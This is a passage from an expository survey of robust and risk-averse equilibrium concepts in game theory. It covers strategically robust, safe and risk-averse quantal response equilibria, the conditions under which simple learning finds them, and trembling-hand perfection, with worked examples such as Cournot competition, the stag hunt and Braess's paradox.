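Strategically robust equilibria exist under the usual conditions for mixed Nash equilibria, which require either finitely many actions or compact action sets with continuous payoffs. The proof is much like the one for robust games, except that the ambiguity set moves with the opponents' strategies. A player's worst-case payoff still changes continuously, because a small change in those strategies moves the set only slightly.

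For games with finitely many actions, Lanzetti and colleagues prove that finding an approximate strategically robust equilibrium is in PPAD, so it is no harder in general than finding a Nash equilibrium. The usual proof for Nash equilibria doesn't carry over because it checks only deviations to single actions. A player's worst-case payoff isn't linear in their strategy, so a mixture can be better than every action in it. They instead use the surrogate game, which is a concave game: each player's payoff is concave in their own choices. An earlier theorem shows that finding an approximate equilibrium of such a game is in PPAD.

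For two players, the problem becomes a linear complementarity problem, a system of linear conditions in which certain quantities are paired and at least one in each pair must be zero. Standard software for computing Nash equilibria solves problems of this form. At the largest radius, the players need only security strategies, which linear programming finds quickly. Lanzetti and colleagues conjecture that robustness might also make the problem easier at smaller radii.

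### When caution acts as a regulariser

If the players choose quantities instead of picking from a list, a mixed strategy can be a distribution over infinitely many actions. But if the original game is concave, there is a strategically robust equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and it still protects each player against opponents who do.

The effect of caution is simplest to see in quadratic games, where a player's payoff is quadratic in their own action a and contains the opponents' actions b only in the product aᵀMb, for some matrix M. Suppose the root-mean-square distance between the opponents' equilibrium action and their actual action is at most ε. Because the payoff is linear in b, only the average deviation matters, and it can be no longer than ε. The worst deviation points directly against Mᵀa, so the payoff falls by

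ε × length of Mᵀa.

This regulariser penalises actions whose payoff depends strongly on what the opponents do. The formula assumes that the opponents' actions are unbounded. If they are bounded, the adversary may be unable to move them as far as ε in the worst direction, so the penalty can be smaller.

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. For two firms, the penalty is εβ times a firm's own output, where β is how much each extra unit lowers the price. A cautious firm therefore behaves as if each unit cost εβ more to produce.

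For example, suppose the price is 12 minus total output and there are no production costs. Without caution, each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. At ε = 3, each acts as if its unit cost were 3 and produces 3 units. The price rises from 4 to 6 and each firm earns 18, the most that two equal firms could earn by colluding. At ε = 6, each produces 2 units and earns 16 again, and at higher ε both earn less than at the Nash equilibrium.

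The firms' gain comes from the buyers, who are not players in this game. As ε increases from 0 to 3, the firms' combined profit rises from 32 to 36, while the buyers' surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, falls from 32 to 18.

Lanzetti and colleagues find the same pattern in experiments with four firms and three markets, whether the firms are identical or have different parameters. Firms cut their output to guard against overproduction by the others, and all of them earn more than at the Nash equilibrium.

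### Does caution raise everyone's payoff?

Lanzetti and colleagues call this effect "coordination via robustification" and report it in several games with finitely many actions. In their inspection game, an agent decides whether to shirk or work, and a principal decides whether to inspect. The agent's payoff comes first:

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Shirk** | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
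| **Work** | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the agent shirks half the time and the principal inspects half the time, which gives the agent a payoff of 5 and the principal −2.5. Suppose the agent guards against the probability of inspection being up to ε higher than expected. The agent is willing to mix only if the worst-case probability of inspection is 1/2, so the equilibrium probability is 1/2 − ε. Similarly, the principal's fear of extra shirking reduces the equilibrium probability of shirking to 1/2 − ε. At ε = 0.25, the payoffs in the original game are 5.625 for the agent and 0.625 for the principal.

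The same mechanism works in any two-player game with two actions each that has a mixed equilibrium, provided that each player's payoff there depends on which action the opponent takes. For a small radius, each player's equilibrium mixture shifts towards the action the opponent prefers them to take. Both players gain, because each benefits from the opponent's shift and loses almost nothing from their own, having been indifferent between their actions. The mechanism does not work in a zero-sum game, because its Nash equilibria remain equilibria at every radius.

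Too much caution can eliminate the gain. In the inspection game, the agent's payoff peaks at ε = 0.25 and falls back to 5 at ε = 0.5. Beyond 0.5, the agent always works and the principal always inspects, which gives the agent 5 and the principal 0.

The choice of starting equilibrium matters more. In another game studied by Lanzetti and colleagues, two players each decide whether to pay 0.4 for a public good worth 1 to each of them, and one contribution is enough to provide it. In the mixed equilibrium, each player contributes with probability 0.6 and earns 0.6. A radius of 0.2 raises the probability to 0.8 and the payoff to 0.64. The game also has two pure equilibria, in which one player contributes and earns 0.6 while the other free rides and earns 1. These equilibria persist up to a radius of 0.4. Beyond that, both players contribute and earn 0.6, which lowers the free rider's payoff by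 0.4 and leaves the contributor's unchanged.

In the stag hunt, caution can make both players worse off. Stag is worth choosing only if the partner strays at most a quarter of the time, so mutual Stag is an equilibrium up to a radius of 1/4, with a payoff of 4 each. At any larger radius, the only equilibrium is mutual Hare, with a payoff of 3 each.

In the mixed equilibrium of the same game, by contrast, the payoff rises with ε. Each hunter chooses Stag with probability 3/4 + ε, so that the probability is still 3/4 in the worst case. The payoff is 3 at ε = 0, 3.34 at ε = 0.1, and almost 4 just before ε reaches 1/4. An analyst who looked only at this equilibrium would conclude that caution improves coordination, up to the point where coordination collapses.

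The table compares the payoffs in the original game when opponents don't stray.

| Game and Nash equilibrium | Payoffs without caution | Radius | Payoffs with caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection, mixed | 5, −2.5 | 0.25 | 5.625, 0.625 |
| Public good, mixed | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.64, 0.64 |
| Public good, one contributes | 0.6, 1 | above 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Stag hunt, mixed | 3, 3 | 0.1 | 3.34, 3.34 |
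| Stag hunt, both hunt stag | 4, 4 | above 0.25 | 3, 3 |
| Crossing, maintain and wait | 10, −1 | 0.2 | 9, −1 |
| Crossing, stop and cross | 0, 10 | 0.2 | 9, −1 |

In the crossing game, deceleration lowers the vehicle's payoff by 1 compared with its preferred pure equilibrium, without raising the family's. Compared with the other pure equilibrium, it raises the vehicle's payoff by 9 and lowers the family's by 11. Neither change benefits both players, although the vehicle's lower exposure to accidents may well justify the loss.

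Lanzetti and colleagues also study a version of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes journeys slower. Two drivers choose between an upper and a lower route. Each journey takes 14 units of time if they choose different routes, 19 if both choose the upper route and 20 if both choose the lower. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver chooses the upper route with probability 6/11, and the average journey takes 16.73 units.

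A new bridge lets a driver combine the congested half of each route. The combined route takes 16 if the other driver is on the upper route, 17 if the other is on the lower route and 22 if both use the bridge. A driver who uses the bridge also slows the other to 19 on the upper route or 20 on the lower. With the bridge, the drivers have a mixed Nash equilibrium in which each takes the upper route with probability 0.5, the lower with probability 0.4 and the bridge with probability 0.1. Their average time is now 17.

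If both drivers guard against total variation deviations of up to 0.1, this equilibrium shifts until neither uses the bridge, and the average time returns to 16.73. Guarding against the other driver using the bridge makes it less attractive, because the slowest outcome is for both drivers to use it. With or without this caution, there are also two faster equilibria, in which one driver always takes the upper route and the other the lower, and both arrive in 14. Lanzetti and colleagues report the equilibrium with the highest total travel time, so their result is about avoiding bad equilibria.

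### Large populations and repeated decisions

A driver in a large city can't track what every other driver is doing. *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) considers games in which a player's cost depends only on their own action and an aggregate, such as average electricity demand. It assumes that each player is too small to affect the aggregate and lets players guard against a set of aggregates around the expected one, so the computation per player doesn't grow with the number of players.

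Feik and colleagues apply this approach to charging electric vehicles, where the price in each hour rises with demand. If we ignore limits on demand, caution adds ε times the length of the vector whose entries are the vehicle's charge in each hour multiplied by that hour's price sensitivity. This penalises charging heavily in a few hours when prices could jump. They find that caution can lower the equilibrium cost for every vehicle. In some of their settings, a well-chosen radius brings the total cost to its lowest possible level. They have not shown that their algorithm always converges.

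In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026) extend the idea to games in which players steer a system over many steps. In one example, the state of the system would grow by 5% per step if left alone. The two players' Nash policies together remove about 7% of the state in each step, so it shrinks by about 2%. If they removed only 5%, the state would not shrink.

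Instead of a radius, Velasevic and colleagues set a fixed price that the adversary pays for moving away from the other players' policies. At a very high price, the adversary stays with those policies and the players are back at a Nash equilibrium. As the price falls to zero, the problem approaches standard robust control, where the other players are treated as arbitrary disturbances. (A separate penalty on the size of the disturbance keeps the adversary's harm finite.)

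Enough caution also makes some of these games easier to solve, as Lanzetti and colleagues had conjectured for finite games. For an endless game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, Velasevic and colleagues prove that sufficiently robust players have an equilibrium in fixed linear policies. Players who repeatedly respond to each other's policies converge to it geometrically if they start close enough. The theorem rules out other such equilibria only within a region that grows as the players become more robust. Velasevic and colleagues also find examples in which caution lowers costs even when nobody strays, but they don't claim that this holds in general.

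A hard limit on deviations can also work in dynamic games. In *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization* (2026), each vehicle or robot plans its distance from another by assuming that the other's control inputs could deviate by up to a fixed total amount.

### Opponents who turn hostile with a fixed probability

An older concept describes the opponent's behaviour directly. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) defines a safe equilibrium for two players, in which player i acts rationally with probability 1 − ε_i and otherwise plays whatever hurts the opponent most. The rational part of each player's strategy is a best response to the opponent's whole mixture, including the hostile part. A player using the concept to choose their own strategy would normally set their own ε_i to zero.

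Ganzfried's first example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves and −1 for swerving while the other goes straight. Both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. Swerving is the better choice when the other driver goes straight more than 10% of the time, so if the second driver has more than a 10% chance of being hostile, the first always swerves. The second driver, whether rational or hostile, then always goes straight, so the first gets −1 and the second gets 1.

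If both drivers instead guard against total variation deviations of more than 0.1, both swerve and get 0. This differs from Ganzfried's example because the second driver there isn't cautious. If we give only the first driver a positive radius, the strategically robust equilibrium is the same as the safe equilibrium.

A safe strategy can differ from both Nash and security strategies. In Ganzfried's second example, a defender chooses which of three targets to protect. A Nash strategy protects them with probabilities of about 0.31, 0.47 and 0.22, and is safe up to a hostility of 0.314. A security strategy, with probabilities of about 0.61, 0.01 and 0.37, is safe at a hostility of 0.569 or higher. Between those two levels, the safe strategy is a third mixture, with probabilities of about 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19.

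Safe equilibria give players some protection against opponents who leave the equilibrium, although Lanzetti and colleagues object that they cannot. Ganzfried's earlier paper does not address this objection, but the protection follows from its definition. Suppose player 1 is never hostile and player 2 is hostile with probability ε. Let ρ be the rational part of player 2's strategy. The hostile part is the worst possible one for player 1, so player 1 would do at least as well against any other. Player 1's strategy is also a best response to the mixture of ρ and this hostile part. Player 1's strategy and the hostile part therefore form an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and player 1's strategy has the best worst-case payoff against all opponents who play ρ with probability 1 − ε and anything otherwise.

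These opponents form an ambiguity set around ρ. If ρ is a single action, the set is exactly the total variation ball of radius ε. In the stag hunt, for instance, mutual Stag again lasts until ε = 1/4. If ρ is a mixture, the total variation ball is larger, because an adversary who can move probability freely can do more than one who only takes over occasionally.

The objection is stronger when both players may be hostile. Player 2's hostile part is then the worst response to player 1's whole mixture, including player 1's own hostile part. It might not be the worst response to player 1's intended strategy, so the guarantee can fail for that strategy.

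Lanzetti and colleagues also object that with more than two players, Ganzfried has to single out one "main" player, who is the target of all the others' hostility and the only one protected. This suits Ganzfried's stated purpose of advising one player, but it doesn't describe a group in which everyone is cautious. The main player's protection is also incomplete. The hostile part of each opponent's strategy is the worst for the main player given what the other opponents do, but two opponents who changed their strategies together could do more harm. The ambiguity sets of Lanzetti and colleagues cover such joint changes.

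Safe equilibria always exist, but Ganzfried proves that finding one is PPAD-hard for any fixed hostility below 1. The proof gives each player an extra action that is terrible for both players. A hostile player always takes it and a rational player never does, so the rational parts of a safe equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In Ganzfried's tests, an exact method solved random two-player games with 20 actions each in under a second on average. With three players and five actions each, it took almost eight minutes.

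## When can simple learning solve the game with added adversaries?

Simple learning can solve the game if players are cautious enough about their opponents and imprecise enough in choosing their own actions. Caution alone can leave the problem PPAD-hard, as it does with uncertain payoffs and safe equilibria. Imprecision alone helps only if it is large compared with the payoffs. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024) prove in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* that players with enough of both can easily learn what they call a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium in every two-player game, whatever the payoffs.

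### Risk aversion as an adversary

A risk-averse player prefers a certain payoff to a gamble with the same average. Mazumdar and colleagues describe this preference with convex risk measures, a tool from mathematical finance. Such a measure gives each uncertain payoff X a risk ρ(X), which the player wants to keep low, and it satisfies three conditions:

- If X pays at least as much as Y in every outcome, X is no riskier than Y.
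- Adding a certain amount m to X lowers its risk by exactly m.
- The risk of an average of two payoffs is at most the average of their risks.

Föllmer and Schied proved that, with finitely many outcomes, every convex risk measure has the form

ρ(X) = max over σ of [expected value of −X under σ, minus D(σ)],

where σ is any probability distribution over the outcomes and D is a convex penalty. The third condition makes ρ convex, so it is the upper envelope of its tangents. The first two conditions force the weights in each tangent to be probabilities. A risk-averse player therefore acts as if an adversary chose the odds and had to pay D(σ) to do so.

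In a game, the uncertainty comes from the opponent's mixed strategy q, and the penalty measures how far σ is from q. The entropic risk measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(σ, q) = Σ σ_j ln(σ_j/q_j), at a price of 1/τ per unit. Here τ measures risk aversion: the larger it is, the less the adversary pays. If u_j is the player's expected payoff when the opponent takes action j, the player values the situation at

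min over σ of [Σ σ_j u_j + KL(σ, q)/τ] = −(1/τ) ln Σ q_j exp(−τu_j).

To prove this, let Z be the sum on the right and let σ\*_j = q_j exp(−τu_j)/Z. Substituting for q_j turns the expression in brackets into −(1/τ) ln Z + KL(σ, σ\*)/τ. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when σ = σ\*, so σ\* is the adversary's best choice. Choosing σ\* shifts probability towards the opponent's most harmful actions.

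In the stag hunt, suppose the partner hunts stag with probability 0.9. Stag then earns 3.6 on average and Hare earns 3. With τ = 1, the adversary lowers the partner's probability of hunting stag to 0.14, and Stag is worth 2.15 to the hunter. With τ = 0.1, Stag is worth 3.52. The hunter switches to Hare when τ rises to about 0.51.

The players are averse only to randomness that comes from others, not to their own. Mazumdar and colleagues need this restriction because an equilibrium may not exist if players are also averse to their own mixing, as Fiat and Papadimitriou showed. In the main version of the model, the adversary picks one distortion for the player's whole mixture, so mixing can protect the player. In matching pennies against an opponent who mixes evenly, always playing heads or always playing tails is worth 0.38 at τ = 1. An even mix is worth 0.5, because it earns 1/2 on average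 whichever side the opponent shows. In a second version, the adversary picks a separate distortion for each of the player's actions, and the even mix is also worth only 0.38.

### Imprecise choices

Mazumdar and colleagues also assume bounded rationality, meaning that players choose better actions more often, but not always. They model this by subtracting εν(p) from the payoff, where ν is a strictly convex regulariser and ε measures how imprecise the player is. In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, each player's strategy maximises the risk-adjusted payoff minus this penalty, given the others' strategies. Such an equilibrium always exists, for the same reason as in robust games.

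The regulariser can be entropy or the log barrier, ν(p) = −Σ ln p_i, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The log barrier produces far more mistakes than entropy does. If one of two actions is worth 3 less than the other and the regulariser's weight ε is 0.05, a player with a log barrier takes the worse action about 1.6% of the time, while a player with an entropy penalty takes it less than once in 10²⁶ choices.

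### One adversary for each player

To compute the equilibrium, Mazumdar and colleagues turn each imaginary adversary into an actual player, so a game with n players becomes a game with 2n. Take two players with strategies p and q and payoff tables R₁ and R₂. Adversary 1 chooses σ₁, a distorted version of q, and adversary 2 chooses σ₂, a distorted version of p. The payoffs on player 1's side are

player 1: pR₁σ₁ + KL(σ₁, q)/τ₁ − ε₁ν(p)

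adversary 1: −pR₁σ₁ − KL(σ₁, q)/τ₁ + ξ₁ν(q).

Player 2 and adversary 2 have matching payoffs with the roles of p and q swapped. The term ξ₁ν(q) doesn't affect adversary 1's choices, because adversary 1 doesn't control q. The term is included only to make the proof below work.

In a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, the two original players are in a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. If player 1 switched from p to another strategy, the new strategy's worst-case payoff would be no better than its payoff against σ₁. That payoff is no better than p's payoff against σ₁, which is p's worst case. Conversely, every risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, together with the adversaries' best choices, is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game.

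### Why average play is an equilibrium

A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by using the best single strategy in every round, given what everyone else did. A no-regret learning rule makes the regret per round shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows. Gradient ascent moves a strategy a small step in the direction that would have raised its last payoff, and it is a no-regret rule if the step sizes are chosen suitably.

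If all players use no-regret rules, the empirical distribution of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player could earn more on average by always playing one strategy.

In most games, the average strategies in such a record need not form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two hunters both hunt stag in half the rounds and both hunt hare in the rest. Each earns 3.5 on average, while always hunting stag would earn 2 and always hunting hare would earn 3, so neither has any regret. But each hunter's average strategy is to hunt stag half the time, and the best response to that is to hunt hare.

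In the larger game with adversaries, the average strategies form an equilibrium under the right conditions. If player 1 holds p fixed, the payoff pR₁σ₁ + KL(σ₁, q)/τ₁ is jointly convex in σ₁ and q. Player 1's average payoff is therefore at least as high when the others' strategies fluctuate as when they stay at their averages. The same holds for adversary 1 if ξ₁ is large enough. Since none of the four has any regret, each earns on average at least as much as if everyone always used their average strategies.

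On the other hand, the total payoff cannot gain from fluctuations. When we add player 1's payoff to adversary 1's, everything cancels except −ε₁ν(p) + ξ₁ν(q). For the other pair, what remains is −ε₂ν(q) + ξ₂ν(p). With positive weights w₁ and w₂ on the two pairs, the total is

−(w₁ε₁ − w₂ξ₂) ν(p) − (w₂ε₂ − w₁ξ₁) ν(q).

If neither bracket is negative, this total is concave, so its average is at most its value at the average strategies. But each of the four earns on average at least their payoff at the average strategies, so each must earn exactly that. None of them can do better by switching strategies against the others' averages, so the average strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

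Both brackets are non-negative if w₁/w₂ lies between ξ₂/ε₁ and ε₂/ξ₁. Such weights exist exactly when

ε₁ε₂ ≥ ξ₁ξ₂.

This is the condition of Mazumdar and colleagues for two players.

The same argument gives error bounds when learning stops early. Suppose the two original players have identical parameters that meet the condition, and no player in the larger game has regret per round above δ. Then no player in the larger game can gain more than 4δ by deviating from the average strategies, and neither original player can raise their penalised, risk-adjusted payoff by more than 8δ.

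### The condition for entropic risk

The parameter ξ₁ has to be large enough to make adversary 1's payoff convex in q for every σ₁. With entropic risk and a log barrier, the part of that payoff that depends on q, apart from terms linear in p, is

Σ (ξ₁ − σ₁_j/τ₁)(−ln q_j).

Since −ln is convex, this is convex as long as no bracket is negative. A probability σ₁_j can be as large as 1, so ξ₁ must be at least 1/τ₁. The condition then becomes

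ε₁τ₁ε₂τ₂ ≥ 1.

Each ε measures how imprecisely a player chooses, and each τ measures how strongly they dislike risk. One player's values can make up for the other's. For example, if player 1 has ε = 0.1 and τ = 1, player 2 could have ε = 1 and τ = 10.

The payoffs don't appear in the condition because changing their scale has opposite effects on the two parameters. Multiplying all payoffs by 10 is equivalent to dividing ε by 10 and multiplying τ by 10, which leaves ετ the same. For the same reason, neither parameter is enough alone. If players are imprecise but risk-neutral, large enough payoffs make their imprecision negligible, and finding their equilibrium is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. If they are risk-averse but perfectly precise, small enough payoffs make their risk aversion negligible.

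The regulariser must also suit the risk measure. Entropy can't be used with entropic risk, because entropy doesn't curve sharply enough near zero probability to make the adversary's payoff convex for any ξ. Mazumdar and colleagues pair entropic risk with the reversed divergence, Σ q_j ln(q_j/σ_j), and again get ε₁τ₁ε₂τ₂ ≥ 1. No regulariser works with a hard radius, where the penalty jumps from zero to infinity at the edge of the ambiguity set, so the theorem doesn't cover strategically robust equilibria.

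### What the condition excludes

Players who are both nearly rational (small ε) and nearly risk-neutral (small τ) fail the condition. To meet it as ε shrinks, τ must grow, and the players move towards their security strategies instead of a Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, point out that this recovers the known result that security strategies are easy to compute.

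In the stag hunt with log barriers and ε = 0.05, two risk-neutral hunters have three symmetric equilibria, in which each hunts stag with probability 0.94, 0.80 and 0.02. These are close to the three Nash equilibria of the original game. If the hunters become risk-averse, the equilibrium near mutual Stag disappears once τ exceeds about 0.1. The condition requires a τ of at least 20, at which the hunters hunt stag less than 2% of the time. With ε = τ = 1, each hunts stag 26% of the time and plans as if the partner did so 11% of the time.

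Any game in which ε₁ε₂ strictly exceeds ξ₁ξ₂ has only one risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues say that a uniqueness result would follow from known links to other classes of games, but it also follows from the proof above. If there were two equilibria, the players could toss a coin each round to choose between them, and no player would have any regret. But because the regularisers are strictly convex, the total payoff would then be strictly lower than at the average strategies, which the proof rules out. Identical hunters with ετ above 1 always hunt hare more often than stag at the single equilibrium.

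The theorem therefore does not provide a general way to find Nash equilibria. A game with several Nash equilibria has only one equilibrium after the change, and it may be far from the Nash equilibrium the players would prefer. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may also work for some players who don't meet it.

### More than two players

For n players, Mazumdar and colleagues require each player's ε to be at least the sum of the other players' risk parameters. These parameters are again 1/τ for entropic risk with log barriers. Their proof averages each opponent's strategy separately and requires the adversary's penalty to be jointly convex in those strategies, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not jointly convex in them when a player has two or more opponents.

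For example, suppose two opponents both take their first action in half of the rounds and both take their second in the other half. An adversary who copies them exactly incurs no penalty. Averaged over the rounds, each opponent mixes evenly, but under the adversary's average choice their actions always match. If the opponents mixed independently, they would match only half the time, so the divergence between the averages is ln 2, or about 0.69. Averaging has therefore raised the penalty from 0 to ln 2, and the proof works only if averaging does not raise it.

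A stricter condition fixes the proof for entropic risk with log barriers. Adding multiples of the opponents' regularisers to each player's payoff changes no one's incentives, and large enough multiples restore the convexity. This works if each ε is at least n − 1 times the sum of the other players' 1/τ, which is double the original requirement for three players.

### Human play in 13 games

Laboratory experiments give another reason to study this equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues cite evidence that people are both risk-averse and imprecise, and that models with both features predict behaviour better than models with only one. To test whether their condition is compatible with human behaviour, they use data from 13 two-player variants of matching pennies with uneven payoffs, 12 from Selten and Chmura and one from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey.

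In the game from Goeree and colleagues, the row player chooses between a safe row that pays 200 or 160 and a risky row that pays 370 or 10. In the Nash equilibrium, this player takes the safe row 53% of the time. As in the earlier coin example, that number depends only on the column player's payoffs, so the row player's attitude to risk does not affect it.

For each of the 13 games, Mazumdar and colleagues find parameters that satisfy their condition and reproduce people's average strategies to within 1%. This is limited evidence, because the model has four adjustable parameters and only two averages to match in each game, one per player. The parameters also differ from game to game, so this doesn't test whether parameters fitted to one game predict play in another. It does show that the condition allows realistic behaviour in these games.

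Mazumdar and colleagues used a simple learning method, running gradient descent on the four players' costs for 10,000 steps. They report that the resulting strategies varied by about 2% over some 20 runs, which is more than the 1% accuracy of the fit.

### Games with many steps

A condition that doesn't depend on the payoffs is especially useful in Markov games. The method works backwards from the last step, as it does with uncertain payoffs. With uncertain payoffs, the values of later states could turn an easy zero-sum game into a stag hunt, but under this condition the one-step games remain easy whatever those values are.

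For the same reason, players can use any convex risk measure for the random transitions between states. It changes only the payoffs of the one-step games, so it doesn't affect the condition. (As printed, the recursion adds a player's future cost to the current reward instead of subtracting it.)

Mazumdar and colleagues show the effect of the parameters using two agents that cross a six-by-six grid beside a cliff. An agent moves as intended 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time when the other is close. With one choice of parameters, the second agent is so cautious that it keeps away from the cliff and the other agent and never reaches its goal. With less risk aversion, it reaches its goal, and the first agent waits until the path is clear.

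If the players don't know the transition probabilities, they can estimate them with a simulator and solve the estimated game. The published sample bound has the number of samples on both sides of the inequality, but the proof gives a usable version. To come within e of an equilibrium, the players need about

H²L²S/e²

samples for each state, joint action and step, ignoring constants and logarithms. H is the number of steps, S is the number of states, and L limits how fast the penalty for distorting transitions can change as the true probabilities change. Total variation has L = 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Mazumdar and colleagues use in the grid example, has no finite L, though they expect similar guarantees to hold for it.

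The players must sample every joint action, so the total number of samples again grows exponentially with the number of players. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth for a related class of games, where each player's uncertainty set depends on both the environment and the other players' combined behaviour. Its algorithm needs polynomially many samples in all the relevant quantities, but it finds a coarse correlated equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium.

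### Too many states to list

In large problems, a learner cannot visit every state and must generalise from those it has seen. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and joint action. Its algorithm estimates the value of each joint action from past episodes and adds a bonus where it has little data, to encourage exploration. It then uses these estimates to compute an approximate risk-averse quantal response equilibrium in each state it encounters.

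The bound concerns how much a player could gain by changing only their own policy, counting the risk and imprecision terms. In each episode, take the player who could gain most. The average of these gains over K episodes is at most about

LB√(d³H³/K) + H(e₁ + L(e₂ + e₃)),

ignoring constants and logarithms. L now limits how strongly the risk measure for transitions can magnify errors, and B is the range of possible values. The errors e₁, e₂ and e₃ come from estimating the risk of the transitions, estimating the risk of the opponents' actions, and solving the one-step games. The number of states doesn't appear. The first term shrinks as the players gain experience, but the second shrinks only if they also reduce these three errors.

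With an entropy regulariser, B is H(1 + ε ln A), where A is the largest number of actions any player has. (Gonzales and colleagues use ε for what is 1/ε here.) B is therefore smaller for more precise players, who have a lower ε. For 10 steps and five actions, lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 reduces B from 26 to 12. In the bound for entropic risk, the solver can also be less accurate when players are more risk-averse.

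Gonzales and colleagues prefer the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium to a Nash equilibrium partly because learners work with estimated payoffs. Suppose two players earn 1 each if both choose A, α each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. A rule that selects the better Nash equilibrium switches from A to B as α rises past 1, so a small estimation error near that point can reverse both players' strategies. Gonzales and colleagues argue that risk-averse quantal response equilibria change smoothly with the payoffs because they are unique.

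This holds only if the players are risk-averse and imprecise enough. In the stag hunt with log barriers and ε = τ = 0.05, both hunters choose stag 93% of the time in one equilibrium and 2% of the time in another, so a learner would need a rule for selecting between them. Gonzales and colleagues derive their explicit bounds for entropic risk with an entropy regulariser, a combination that the two-player theorem doesn't cover, so their guarantee relies on an accurate solver for the one-step games.

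## Which equilibria of the original game survive as the perturbation shrinks?

In a game with finitely many actions, an equilibrium survives every kind of small perturbation if each player would lose by switching to any other action. van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, calls such an equilibrium strict and notes that it must be in pure strategies, so some games have none. Other equilibria survive some perturbations but not others, depending on what the analyst perturbs. As the perturbation shrinks, so does the most a player could gain by deviating, so every limit of perturbed equilibria is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, but some Nash equilibria are not such limits.

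### Trembling hands

In this game, both players get 1 if they play Top and Left, and nothing otherwise:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(Top, Left) is an equilibrium. So is (Bottom, Right), because neither player can reach the 1 alone.

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, perturbs a game by requiring players to choose every action with at least some small probability, as if their hands might tremble. Suppose the minimum is 0.01. The column player then plays Left at least 1% of the time, so Top is worth at least 0.01 to the row player and Bottom is worth nothing. The row player therefore plays Top as often as the rule allows, 99% of the time, and the column player does the same with Left. The same reasoning applies to any minimum above zero, so as the minimum shrinks,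 the perturbed equilibria approach (Top, Left) and never (Bottom, Right).

In each perturbed game, players must play every action with at least some minimum probability, which may differ between actions. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if equilibria of the perturbed games converge to it for some sequence of minimums shrinking to zero. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium, because each perturbed game has an equilibrium for the same reason the original does, and any sequence of strategies has a subsequence that converges.

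A perfect equilibrium never uses a weakly dominated action, one that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. When every opposing action has positive probability, the dominated action is strictly worse, so the player uses it only with the minimum probability the perturbation imposes, which shrinks to zero. With two players, every equilibrium in which neither strategy is weakly dominated is also perfect. By linear programming duality, each player's strategy is then a best reply to some strategy r that uses all of the opponent's actions. It is also a best reply to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, and so to any average of the two. These averages can serve as the trembles because they converge to the opponent's equilibrium strategy as the weight on r shrinks to zero.

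Perfection doesn't favour equilibria with high payoffs. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, gives this game:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

The Nash equilibria are (Top, Left), (Middle, Centre) and (Bottom, Right). Only (Middle, Centre) is perfect, although both players would get twice as much at (Bottom, Right). Middle is as good as Bottom against Right and better against Centre, so even the slightest chance of Centre makes the row player prefer Middle.

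Trembles can eliminate an equilibrium even when they don't hurt the player who faces them. In the first game, a column player who slips from Right to Left can only help the row player. An adversary who wants to hurt the row player would therefore leave Right in place, so the worst-case payoff is 0 from both Top and Bottom. This makes (Bottom, Right) a strategically robust equilibrium at every radius, even though it does not survive any tremble.

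### A player's own slips

Selten developed perfect equilibrium for games played in several moves, where an equilibrium may prescribe foolish behaviour in situations that never arise when players follow it. Trembles make every situation possible, so players need a sensible plan for each one. Selten proved that every finite game of this kind has a perfect equilibrium if the players never forget what they knew or did.

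In such games, players who expect trembles must also allow for their own later mistakes. *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) illustrates this with two players who vote on which of them will decide for both. A coin toss breaks a tie. Each player gets 10 if the decision is right. If it is wrong, the player who made it gets 0 and the other gets 1.

Suppose each player would make the wrong decision by accident 1% of the time. A player who decides expects a payoff of 9.9, and a player who leaves the decision to the other expects 9.91. More generally, a player who is at least as likely to slip as the other does better by voting for the other. So in every perfect equilibrium, at least one player votes for the other with certainty. But a player who considered only the other's slips would expect 10 from deciding, and would vote for themselves. Hillas and Kohlberg note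 that both players vote for themselves in the only equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies.

Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium removes the conflict by having players guard against other players' mistakes and ignore their own. The two concepts differ in the same way as the adversaries in earlier sections, which either take over a player's own actions or make opponents deviate. Blume and Meier (2019) point out in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that perfect equilibria exclude weakly dominated strategies when Selten's trembles apply to whole strategies, but not always when they apply move by move.

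### When costly slips are rarer

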